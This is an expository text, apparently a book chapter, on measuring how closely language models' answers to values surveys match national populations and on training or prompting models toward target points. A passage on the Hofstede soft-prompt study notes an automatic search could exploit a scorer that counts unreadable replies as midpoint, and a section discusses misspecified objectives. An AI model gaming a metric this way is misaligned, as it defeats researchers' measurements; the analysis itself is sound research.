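When a model refuses a question, the researcher can calculate its position with the lowest and highest possible answers and report the range between them. On the map of Daryani and colleagues, homosexuality makes up one fifth of the self-expression axis and has a standard deviation of 3.21, so changing the answer from 1 to 10 moves a model by 9 / 3.21 / 5 = 0.56 units. Abortion makes up one eighth of the other axis and has a standard deviation of 2.81, which gives 9 / 2.81 / 8 = 0.40 units. A model that refused both questions, as Llama3.1-8B did, could be anywhere in a rectangle 0.56 units wide and 0.40 high, even if all its other answers were stable.

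## Choosing how to measure the distance

Map distance is one way to score a model against a country. Researchers can also compare the average answer to each question, how often each answer occurs, or how answers to different questions correlate. Which model is closest to a population often depends on the measure, because each measure ignores different kinds of error.

### Four models and one country

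In an invented country, 100 people respond to two statements, "God is important in my life" and "Abortion is never justifiable". They can disagree (scored 0), be unsure (0.5) or agree (1). Four models, named here after their faults, each respond to both statements 100 times.

| Answers to the two statements | Country | Swapped | Unsure | Unlinked | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with both | 30 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 52 |
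| Unsure about both | 20 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Disagree with both | 30 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 12 |
| Agree on God, disagree on abortion | 10 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| Disagree on God, agree on abortion | 10 | 40 | 5 | 20 | 8 |

The map has one axis, the average of the two scores. Here are five ways to compare a model with the country:

- **Map distance** is √Σ(aⱼ − bⱼ)², where aⱼ and bⱼ are the positions of the country and the model on axis j.
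- **Mean squared difference** is (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², where xᵢ and yᵢ are their average answers to item i, on a scale from 0 to 1, and n is the number of items. It is the squared item distance divided by n, so it includes the residual that map distance leaves out.
- **Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence** is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ), where pₖ is the share of people who choose answer k and qₖ is the share of the model's answers that are k. Researchers average it over the items.
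- **Wasserstein distance** is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other, counting how many answers have to move and how far along the scale.
- **Self-correlation distance** is √Σ(rᵢⱼ − sᵢⱼ)², where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between items i and j among the people and sᵢⱼ is the same correlation across the model's runs. The sum covers every cell of the correlation table, so each pair of items counts twice.

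| | Swapped | Unsure | Unlinked | Traditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map distance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Mean squared difference | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Self-correlation distance | 0.35 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The Swapped model's errors on God and abortion cancel on the axis, as model B's did earlier. Mean squared difference detects these errors, but it can't detect that the Unsure model gives noncommittal answers too often, because that model's averages are right.

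KL divergence and Wasserstein distance both detect the fence-sitting but differ in how heavily they penalize it. KL divergence ignores the order of the answers, so confusing "agree" with "unsure" counts as much as confusing "agree" with "disagree". It also becomes infinite if the model never gives an answer that some people gave, and it depends on which distribution comes first. Between Americans and Britons, for example, it is 0.07 in one direction and 0.15 in the other. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues used Wasserstein distance in *Whose Values Prevail?* because it takes account of the order of the answers. They divided it by the number of options minus one, as in the table, so that questions with long and short scales count equally.

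The Unlinked model gives every answer exactly as often as the country's people do. But people who consider God important usually also reject abortion (the correlation is .5), while the model's answers to the two statements are unrelated. Only the last measure detects this difference. A single axis through the two items would reproduce 75 percent of the variance in the country's answers but 50 percent in the model's, the same as for any two unrelated questions.

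*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) points out a practical consequence. Survey researchers judge a scale's reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how the answers vary together. Alpha would be .67 for the country's two items and zero for the Unlinked model's, so a researcher who tried out a new questionnaire on the model would wrongly discard the questionnaire.

Comparing correlations is not enough by itself either. The Traditional model's self-correlation distance is zero although its answers are much too conservative.

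### A close match with the wrong structure

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) introduced the self-correlation distance and compared it with mean squared difference and KL divergence. The study asked four models 143 questions from the World Values Survey in English, German and Czech. The human data came from the United States, Britain, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China.

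Half the prompts asked for a number only, and half asked the model to reason step by step first. Libovický also compared greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, with sampling, which allows some randomness. The model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so each sampled conversation could count as one respondent.

These results compare sampled answers to English prompts with American respondents' answers. The correlation norm measures how strongly the answers are correlated with one another overall, and it is 1.66 for Americans.

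| | Mean squared difference | KL divergence | Correlation norm | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, number only | 0.073 | 2.99 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3, reasoning | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.041 | 0.77 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, reasoning | 0.022 | 0.26 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.059 | 0.72 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning | 0.125 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
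| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.074 | 1.27 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoning | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| British people | 0.009 | 0.07 | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| Iranian people | 0.046 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

Mistral with reasoning had the lowest mean squared difference, 0.022, the same as between Britain and Czechia. By that measure, the model was closer to Americans than Iranians are. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, while the distances between the six human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

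The averages can be so close while the structure is so far off because, as with the Unlinked model, averages don't show which answers come from the same respondent. Suppose that 40 of a model's runs agree with both statements in the earlier example, 20 are unsure about both and 40 disagree with both. Every average and share matches the country's, but the correlation is 1 instead of .5. The model has produced consistent believers and consistent unbelievers, but nobody who is religious and relaxed about abortion. Libovický gives a similar explanation, that the models generate typical cases.

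Putting all the questions in one conversation may encourage this, since the model can see its earlier answers and, in the reasoning condition, its arguments for them. The correlation norm rose with reasoning in three of the four models, but in Qwen it fell by more than half, so this can't be the full explanation.

### Too strong, or in the wrong places

The self-correlation distance combines two errors. A model's correlations can be too strong, or they can connect the wrong questions. The published norms allow a rough separation, using the same rule that gives the third side of a triangle. If R and S are the two correlation tables and ‖R‖ is the norm of R, then

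‖R − S‖² = ‖R‖² + ‖S‖² − 2 ‖R‖ ‖S‖ cos θ

The cosine is 1 when one table is just a stronger version of the other. For Mistral with reasoning, the equation 1.62² = 2.80² + 1.66² − 2 × 2.80 × 1.66 × cos θ gives a cosine of .86. The same calculation gives .88 for British people and .85 for Iranians. Mistral therefore seems to have linked roughly the right questions, about as well as people from another country do, but far too strongly. Llama with reasoning has almost exactly the American norm but a cosine of only .71, so its links had about the right overall strength but were often between the wrong questions.

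This assumes that the norms and distances are on the same scale. They must have been scaled down somehow, because a table for 143 questions has 143 ones on its diagonal, which alone would give it a norm of about 12.

Whether better averages come with worse structure depends on the model. Across all the setups, mean squared difference and self-correlation distance correlated at −.39, so setups that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. The correlation was −.66 for Mistral but slightly positive for EuroLLM and Qwen. Reasoning improved both measures for Qwen and worsened both for EuroLLM.

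The four models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and now old, but more recent work has found the same kind of error. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites one study in which simulated philosophers' answers correlated too strongly across questions and another in which models answered "too consistently".

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) measured pattern and strength separately. They compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like ten groups of people, including Germans, women and conservatives. The first was to describe the group in the prompt, and the second was to use OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of each group. They sampled 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions.

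OpinionGPT came closer than prompting to the human answer shares for eight of the ten groups. Prompting better matched the pattern of correlations, but it scored only .158, against .090 for OpinionGPT, where 1 is a perfect match. Two random halves of the human data matched at .999. OpinionGPT was slightly better at matching the strength of the correlations.

These correlations are calculated across ten group averages, not across individual people. Because there are so few groups and some overlap (German women count in two), a few unusual groups can change many correlations at once. Still, the gap between .158 and .999 is too wide for that to explain, and researchers who reported only answer shares would have recommended OpinionGPT without reservation.

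### The cultural fixation index

Brazil and Turkey score 38 and 37 on Hofstede's individualism dimension, although Brazilians' beliefs and values vary much more from person to person. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, use this example to argue against measuring cultural distance with averages. Their alternative, the cultural fixation index, adapts a statistic that geneticists use to measure how far two populations differ in their gene variants. For two populations of equal size and a single question, it is

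index = (H_total − H_within) / H_total

H_total is the chance that two people drawn at random from the combined population give different answers. H_within is the chance that two people from the same country do, averaged over the two countries. If everyone in one country says yes and everyone in the other says no, H_total is 0.5, H_within is 0 and the index is 1. If a third of one country and two thirds of the other say yes, the index is (0.500 − 0.444) / 0.500 = 0.11.

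Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged the index over a large set of World Values Survey questions, using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries. They first merged graded answers into two to four categories, so that "very important" and "rather important" count as the same answer. This keeps national habits of choosing extreme answers from distorting the index, but it hides real differences of degree.

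On the index, Canada is 0.026 from the United States, Japan is 0.115 and Egypt is 0.234. Sweden (0.115) and Colombia (0.102) are about equally far from the United States but 0.261 from each other. The average distance between regions of India is 0.11, nearly that between the United States and Japan, so a single target for India would hide large regional differences.

In the worked example, the index is 0.09 for the Unsure model and 0.03 for both the Swapped and the Traditional model. It is zero for the Unlinked model because the index compares answers one question at a time. *Machine Learning Culture* proposes a different measure, based on how accurately a computer program can tell two countries' respondents apart. A program given both answers together could tell the Unlinked model from the country's people with 60 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

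Applying the index to a language model requires deciding what the spread of its answers means. Suppose a country splits 80 to 20 on a yes-or-no question, and the model always gives the majority's answer. The index is (0.18 − 0.16) / 0.18 = 0.11, the same as for the two countries that split one third to two thirds in opposite directions. That penalty is fair if the model is supposed to simulate a population, but not if it is supposed to give each user one sensible default answer.

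Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, used the index indirectly to study a language model. They asked OpenAI's GPT World Values Survey questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For each of 65 nations, they correlated GPT's average answers with the population's. They then compared these correlations with the published index distances from the United States, which were available for 49 nations. The farther a nation was from the United States on the index, the less GPT's answers tended to resemble its population's (r = −.70). They did not calculate a fixation index for GPT itself.

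This is good evidence that GPT's averages were closer to those of Americans and similar populations. It doesn't show that GPT's spread of answers resembled theirs, which is what the index was designed to measure. GPT's resemblance to a nation also correlated at .85 with income per head and with the UN's Human Development Index, so wealth summarizes the pattern at least as well as distance from the United States does.

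When Atari and colleagues ran a principal component analysis on all 262 variables, GPT lay near Western countries on the first two components, which explained 34.3 percent of the variance. On the third and fourth components, it was an outlier among the human populations, so a map of only the first two would have made it look like an ordinary Western country.

### Closer, but in the wrong direction

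When researchers name a country in the prompt, they usually report how much the distance fell. *Prompt and Prejudice* (Rajesh, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, also checked whether models moved in the right direction. It tested eight models on eight countries, using the Inglehart-Welzel framework. Naming the country often reduced the distance, but unevenly across countries and models. Models that got closer did not always move in the right direction.

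Suppose a country is 3 units to the left of a model on the map and 1 unit above it, so its people are more secular and much less self-expressive. After the researcher names the country, the model moves 2 units left and 1 unit down. Its distance from the country falls from √(3² + 1²) = 3.16 to √(1² + 2²) = 2.24. The researcher would report this as a 29 percent improvement, although the model has become more traditional when it should have become more secular.

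One way to measure directional accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the model's movement m and the movement t that would have taken it to the country:

cos θ = (m · t) / (‖m‖ ‖t‖)

Here the cosine is (2 × 3 − 1 × 1) / (2.24 × 3.16) = .71, an angle of 45 degrees. A model that moves at 90 degrees or more from the right direction always ends up farther away, so a fall in distance guarantees that the overall direction was roughly right. The model may still have moved the wrong way on one axis or on individual questions. A model that moves straight toward the country will also end up farther away if it goes more than twice as far as it should, which can happen when it exaggerates a national stereotype.

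In the thesis, the models' default positions also covered a much narrower region of the map than the eight countries did. A model that starts far from most countries can reduce its average distance by moving toward the middle of them, whatever country the prompt names. The cosine would show this for countries on the near side of the middle, where the model would be moving the wrong way.

### When countries move closer together

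All the scores so far compare a model with one country at a time. A developer who wants a model to adapt to its users also needs it to preserve the differences between countries. Suppose people in two countries rate the acceptability of homosexuality at 8 and 2 on average. When answering for these countries, one model gives 8 and 6, and another gives 10 and 4. Both have an average error of 2 points, but the first model shrinks the gap between the countries from 6 points to 2, while the second preserves it.

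Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, looked for this effect in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini. They used 13 survey questions about whether actions such as tax cheating, abortion and political violence are justifiable. The model answered each question ten times in every language used in the survey interviews. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews.

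For every pair of countries, they then calculated

Δ = (distance between the two populations) − (distance between the model's two sets of answers)

Both distances are the square root of the mean squared difference over the questions. A positive Δ means the model places the two countries closer together than they really are. This happened mainly between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world. Within each group, distances tended to grow slightly, except between countries that share a language.

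The questions on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex account for most of the compression. In every language, the model's answers to them clustered around the levels typical of WEIRD countries. Those countries are more accepting, so the model must have been more permissive than people elsewhere, though one passage in the study says it was more restrictive. The model condemned nearly all the offenses it was asked about, such as tax cheating and bribery, in every language. But its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's answers do.

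Some of the compression comes from the design. Interviewers in Kenya conducted 86 percent of their interviews in English, so the English answers that make up the model's whole score for Britain also make up 86 percent of its score for Kenya. The two scores could hardly have been far apart, whatever the model had learned about Kenyans. The same applies to Spain and Latin America. A prompt that named the country would separate the effect of the language from the model's picture of the people. The design less easily explains the clustering across unrelated languages, but gpt-4o-mini is a small model from the GPT-4 generation, and newer models may keep countries further apart.

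### What better measures cost

Tao and colleagues placed a model on the map using 100 answers, from ten questions in ten wordings each. A study with 143 questions and 500 runs requires 71,500 answers for each model, language and type of prompt. Libovický found that mean squared difference stabilized after about 100 samples, while KL divergence stabilized only after several hundred. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed used one to ten samples.

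Correlations are even harder to estimate. The 143 questions form 10,153 pairs, and with 100 runs, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about .1 between unrelated answers. These chance correlations add up across the pairs, so even a perfect imitation of the population would have a self-correlation distance well above zero.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) solves this well by scoring the real answers of 100 people against its full sample of 263, the same way it scores a language model. This shows how well a perfect simulator could do with that many respondents. It also compares models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents whose answer shares and rank correlations match the human data, without using a language model. A language model that can't beat the copula adds nothing to what the human data already contained.

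The choice of measure can also restrict which models researchers test. To get answer shares efficiently, Qi and colleagues read them from the probabilities a model assigns to each option. They used GPT-3.5 because newer models such as GPT-4 gave extreme probabilities and refused more questions.

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) warn in *Multilingual != Multicultural* that a newer model may seem better aligned simply because its answers vary less. They compared the share of a model's answers in favor of each topic with the share of people in favor. The models' answers were less consistent from one run to the next than resampled survey data, for which the correlations were between .66 and .84.

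Richer measures are also harder to interpret. Readers can take the square root of a mean squared difference of 0.022 to get 0.15, or about 1.3 points on a ten-point question. A self-correlation distance of 1.62 is hard to interpret without knowing that human populations differ by 0.64 to 0.95. Readers also can't tell from either number which countries a model resembles, which they can see at a glance on a map.

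Measuring how a model's answers correlate across runs is not always necessary. For a chatbot that gives one default answer to each question, I would use the mean squared difference over all the items and list the largest errors, because these correlations matter little to someone who sees a single reply. A company that sells simulated survey respondents needs to match the correlations too, since its customers will use the answers to sort people into groups.

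## Training or prompting a model toward a point on the map

Once researchers have a target point and a way to measure distance, they can search automatically for changes that bring a model closer to it. The search can adjust the model's weights, a prompt placed before the user's question, or the model's internal activity while it runs. The methods below use different maps, but each guides the search with a handful of scores.

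### Rewarding replies for their scores on ten values

Jing Yao and colleagues built *Value FULCRA* (2024), a dataset of about 5,000 model replies, each scored on Schwartz's ten basic values. A positive score means that the reply promotes the value, a negative score means that it goes against it, and zero means that the value isn't involved. The same work introduced BaseAlign, which trains a model in four steps:

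1. The developer sets a target score for each of the ten values, by hand or from human survey data.
2. The model replies to a prompt.
3. A second model scores the reply on the ten values.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model's weights so that replies with scores close to the target become more likely.

The original BaseAlign drops any value on which a reply scores between -0.3 and 0.3. This is sensible, because a soup recipe doesn't need to promote universalism. But it also lets the model reduce its distance by avoiding a subject. If the target for universalism is 1, a reply that scores 0.5 is half a point away, while a reply that scores 0.2 isn't penalized on that value at all.

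Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, extended the method to other sets of values and derived the target from human preferences. Their data consisted of pairs of replies in which people had preferred one to the other. For each value, they chose the target x that minimizes

Σ (|x − w| − |x − l|)

where w is the score of the preferred reply and l is the score of the rejected one.

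This formula can turn a narrow majority into an extreme target. Suppose 100 people compare a reply that scores 1 on tradition with one that scores −1. If 51 prefer the traditional reply, the best target is 1, and if 49 do, it is −1. If they split evenly, every target between −1 and 1 is equally good. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that BaseAlign assumes a single, consistent target.

A model trained toward Schwartz's values scored 2.13 for helpfulness and −1.40 for harmlessness, compared with 2.15 and −1.52 in the original work. Higher is better on both. A different target with five values did slightly better. These scores measure how helpful and harmless the replies are, not whether the model's values resemble those of any population.

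### Tuning a prompt to six Hofstede scores

A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a short series of such lists that a program has tuned directly, so it need not correspond to any words. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) tuned soft prompts of ten lists each to make models answer Hofstede's questionnaire like people in Saudi Arabia, the United States, China or India. They did not change the models' weights.

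The researchers tried to minimize the average absolute difference between the model's six scores and the country's published ones. A model has no scores until it has answered the whole questionnaire, so they couldn't calculate which small change to the prompt would help most. Instead, they used an evolutionary search that tested seven candidate prompts, combined them to make new ones, favored those with smaller differences, and repeated this for up to 50 rounds.

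The current questionnaire has 24 questions about values, four for each score. Power distance, for example, is

35 × (answer 7 − answer 2) + 25 × (answer 20 − answer 23) + a constant

If a model raises its answers to questions 7 and 2 by one point each, its power distance score stays the same. With 24 answers and six scores, there are 18 independent ways to change the answers without affecting the objective.

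The error fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and country. It fell from 37.1 to 7.7 points for Llama 3.2 3B with Saudi Arabia, and it fell from 21.9 to 2.9 for Llama 3.1 8B with the United States. It rose only for Mistral 7B with India, from 11.6 to 15.7. These errors were measured on the same questions that guided the search, because leaving some out would have changed what the scores mean.

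Masoud and colleagues therefore also compared the models with the World Values Survey, using the two Inglehart-Welzel axes and Welzel's indices of secular and emancipative values. Giving a model a few handwritten examples of a country's culture produced a smaller error than the soft prompt in nine of the 16 cases, including all four for Saudi Arabia, but the soft prompts did better in 12 cases at putting the four scores in the right order. Mistral, which had moved away from its Hofstede target for India, moved closer on the World Values Survey scores.

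This is some evidence that the prompts do more than fit one questionnaire, but the second test also uses summary scores, so it can't show whether individual answers improved. More direct evidence comes from 30 other prompts per country, for which three GPT models judged which of two replies was more culturally appropriate. For most combinations, they chose replies produced with soft prompts in most comparisons, though the advantage was weaker for the United States and for the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek.

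The scoring program counted any reply it couldn't interpret as 3, the middle of the scale. All six Hofstede formulas depend on differences between answers, so a model that wrote only nonsense would still receive a complete profile, consisting of the formulas' six constants. An automatic search can exploit this, so researchers should report how many replies were readable.

### Rewriting the instruction

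Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, used the Inglehart-Welzel map directly. Their starting point was cultural prompting with a sentence such as "You are a citizen of X." They then used DSPy, software for optimizing prompts, to search for a better instruction:

1. A language model proposes several versions of the instruction.
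2. The model under study answers the ten survey questions with each version, once for every training country.
3. The program calculates each version's average map distance to those countries.
4. It uses the results to choose or propose further versions, and keeps the one with the smallest average distance.

The researchers tried two search procedures. COPRO repeatedly rewrites the best instruction so far, while MIPROv2 searches more broadly and can also add worked examples. For each procedure, either a small model (Llama 3.2 1B) or a large one (gpt-oss-120b) proposed the instructions. To test whether an instruction worked for new countries, they tuned it on 80 percent of the countries and measured distances to the rest, repeating this until every country had been in the test group.

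The table shows the average map distances, with MIPROv2 and the large proposer in the last column:

| Model | No country named | Handwritten country prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

This setup beat the handwritten prompt for four of the five models. Across both procedures, both proposers and all five models, optimization beat the handwritten prompt in only eight of 20 cases, although the study's introduction says it did so in most settings. Four of those eight cases involved Llama 4.

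Testing on new countries is a strength because a single instruction has to work for all of them, so it can't just encode the answers that put a model on Jordan's point. But tuning and testing use the same ten questions, so the results show that the instructions work for other countries, not that they improve answers to other questions. Eren and colleagues say that a smaller distance doesn't necessarily mean culturally appropriate behavior in conversation or document analysis. They also found that some prompts improved the average but made results worse for particular countries.

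### Steering through everyday scenarios

Earlier studies found that models often refuse survey questions or give neutral answers. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) replaces the ten questions of the Inglehart-Welzel map with 600 everyday dilemmas. For example, a question about the importance of God might become a dilemma about whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. The model chooses between two options, and the probabilities it assigns to them determine its position on the map.

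The researchers then used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity without retraining it. They recorded the activity when a dilemma was paired with the secular option, subtracted the activity when it was paired with the traditional one, and averaged the differences over many dilemmas. They added the resulting steering vector to the model's activity at four layers while it read new dilemmas. They chose the steering strength that brought the model closest to the target country on dilemmas they had set aside.

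One study tested three small models, from Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets. For all three models, steering combined with a detailed prompt reduced the average map distance more than either method alone. The improvement was statistically significant for every pairing of model and country except Gemma with Denmark. General ability fell somewhat, with accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test dropping from 61 to about 53 percent for Gemma and from 73 to 70 percent for Qwen.

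Pushing a model along one axis also moved it along the other. Steering alone produced between 0.72 and 0.81 units of unintended movement for each intended unit, and adding a prompt reduced this to between 0.53 and 0.74. Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also correlated among countries, at 0.47. If both axes had the same spread, a country one unit higher on one would average only 0.47 units higher on the other, so the human correlation seems to explain only part of the effect.

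The map distance reflects movement along the second axis but not changes in the residual. The dilemmas may also not measure the same things as the survey. When 65 people in Vietnam answered both, their survey answers significantly predicted their choices in the dilemmas for only six of the ten questions.

### What happens to the residual

In an example map, one axis weights each of four standardized items by 1/2. A population answers x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and a model starts at y = (0, −2, 0, 2), so their scores on the axis are 2 and 0, and the map distance is 2. Their answers differ by 1, 3, 1 and 1, so the item distance is √12, or about 3.46.

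Training by gradient descent changes the answers in the direction that reduces the squared map distance fastest. If w is the list of weights, the squared distance and its gradient are

D = (w · (y − x))²

∇D = 2 (w · (y − x)) w

The gradient is always a multiple of w, and the four weights are equal, so every step raises all four answers by the same amount. Training stops at (1, −1, 1, 3), where the model's score is 2 and the map distance is zero. But the model is still two points too low on the second item and two points too high on the fourth, so its item distance is √8, or 2.83. The residual was also 2.83 at the start, by the Pythagorean decomposition of item distance, so training removed only the disagreement along the axis.

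In practice, training adjusts a model's weights rather than its answers. Changing the weights to affect one answer usually affects others too, and some answers are easier to shift than others. The same starting point can therefore lead to different outcomes:

| Which answers move | Final answers | Map distance | Item distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally | (1, −1, 1, 3) | 0 | 2.83 |
| Only the second | (0, 2, 0, 2) | 0 | 2.00 |
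| Only the fourth | (0, −2, 0, 6) | 0 | 6.00 |

All three outcomes get a perfect score. In the second row, the answer that was furthest off happened to be the easiest to change, so the residual shrank. In the third row, an answer that was already too high rose further, leaving the model's answers much further from the population's than before training.

The correlations that a model has learned from human writing can prevent this only if they move the answers that are too low more than the rest. Suppose instead that training on any one answer moves each of the other three by a fraction c as much. All four answers then move 1 + 3c times as fast as they would without this spillover, but still by equal amounts, so the model reaches the target sooner with the same residual.

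Penalizing a model for departing from its original behavior, as developers often do in reinforcement learning, doesn't solve the problem either. If the penalty depends on how far the answers move, moving all four equally reaches the target with the smallest penalty and leaves the residual unchanged. Evolutionary search and prompt rewriting don't follow a gradient, but nothing about them favors the second row of the table over the third.

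Naming a country in the prompt may improve the outcome, because the model may know something about how people there answer each question. Dang and colleagues used detailed prompts that also describe the country's typical survey answers in words. This information can reduce the residual, but it comes from the prompt and the model's knowledge, and distance on the map can't show whether the residual shrank.

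The simplest remedy is to replace the map distance with the item distance. Its square has the gradient 2(y − x), so minimizing it moves the model toward the population's answers. A study like that of Eren and colleagues would need no extra data, because the model has already answered all ten questions and the country means are available. The researchers could still plot the results on the map.

### When an objective leaves something out

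Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied a more general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the objective given to an AI system mentions only some of them. They assume that:

- more of every attribute makes the person better off;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so that increasing one leaves less for the others;
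- the system keeps increasing the attributes in its objective for as long as it can.

Under these assumptions, the system takes resources away from the attributes its objective omits until those attributes reach their lowest possible level. Under some further conditions, the person can end up arbitrarily badly off.

Map distance doesn't meet these assumptions. Giving a more secular answer about God doesn't use up any resource required for an answer about abortion. Each question also has a best answer, the population's own, and moving past it makes the match worse. The pressure stops when the model reaches the target, because the distance can't fall below zero. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the residual will grow, let alone without limit.

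Map distance leaves out certain combinations, such as the difference between the second answer and the fourth. It doesn't omit any single attribute, because every item contributes to the axis. In both cases, a good score provides no evidence about whatever the objective omits.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to keep the omitted attributes at their original levels, which works well if those levels were acceptable. Descent already does this in the four-item example, but the model keeps a residual of 2.83 because it disagreed with the population before training. The second is to let the person revise the objective as the system's effects become clear, for instance by adding an item when the model's answers to it start to drift.

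### Training on the survey answers themselves

If the problem comes from reducing answers to a few scores, training on the original answers should avoid it. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters this way, without using a map. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The examples came from individual respondents to the World Values Survey, 20 from each of 14 countries.

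In the test, each model answered 31 questions as another 80 respondents per country, given each person's nationality, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status. Alignment was the average similarity between the model's answer and the real person's, with partial credit for a nearby answer on an ordered scale. Diversity was the average difference between the answers a model gave for people from different countries.

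Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100. It also made the answers much more uniform:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Share of answers that match the most common human answer | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |
| Different answers used per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |

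Some of this follows from how the researchers measured alignment. Suppose 70 percent of people in every country say yes to a yes-or-no question. A model that always says yes matches a random person 70 percent of the time and has a diversity of zero. A model that says yes 70 percent of the time is more realistic, with the same diversity as people (42), but it gets a lower alignment score because it matches a random person only 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

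The human figure of 37.9 is also hard for a model to reach legitimately, because it includes disagreements between people who fit the same description, and the models were given only the description. Good guesses about a married, middle-class Nigerian woman will vary less than the answers of the women who fit that description. So unless a model adds randomness, its answers should be less diverse than people's, even if it predicts them as well as possible.

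But the models lost more than accurate prediction required. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of respondents said "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time. The researchers suggest this answer is a strategic compromise because it lies next to other common ones. By their own measure, though, always answering "somewhat" would have scored about 0.79, compared with 0.74 for "not very much". On religious attendance, a fine-tuned Qwen model mostly gave an answer that only 6 percent of people had chosen.

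Alignment also fell for some groups even when it rose on average. For one description of a Nigerian respondent, it fell in every model family, in the worst case from 51.5 to 37.6.

Zhang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network, though they present this as an interpretation, not as proof of the cause. In most of their tests, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons that were most active on the survey questions before fine-tuning were still among the most active afterwards. Training each model on data from only 280 people may also matter.

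The study shows that including every item isn't enough to preserve disagreement, so switching to item distance is not a complete remedy. An objective based on country means, whether on a map or item by item, rewards one average answer per country and has no information about how much people there differ. Training on such an objective may reduce the variation in a model's answers even more, but testing this would take a separate experiment, because the models in the study learned from individual answers.

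### Pushing one value at a time

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tried to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's values at a time and checked how the other nine changed. They did not reduce a map distance or train models on survey answers, but their approach is useful for understanding the residual, which depends on how a change in one answer spreads to others.

The dataset has 29,568 combinations of a social situation, a value, and an action that expresses or suppresses it. Four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B) rated the actions before and after the researchers tried to strengthen the value of security or to weaken power, hedonism or stimulation. The researchers prompted all four models with two, four or eight examples. They also trained Qwen in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with direct preference optimization, in which a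 model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

For every pair of values, they calculated whether the changes in the two went together from one situation to the next. They then combined these correlations into a single number, the value alignment tax:

tax = ‖R‖ / √10

R is the table of correlations between the changes in the ten values, and ‖R‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With the prompts, the tax ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. The sum must exclude each value's correlation with itself, because those ten entries alone would give a tax of 1. Without them, a tax of 0.12 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.04 between the changes in two values.

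The tax was also about the same whether or not the prompts worked. With Gemini, they changed hedonism by 0.65 to 0.83 in the intended direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the tax was 0.12 to 0.13. With GPT-4o-mini, they changed it by only 0.02 to 0.06, and the tax was 0.13 to 0.14. If the tax came mainly from changing the target value, it should have been higher with Gemini, where the value changed more.

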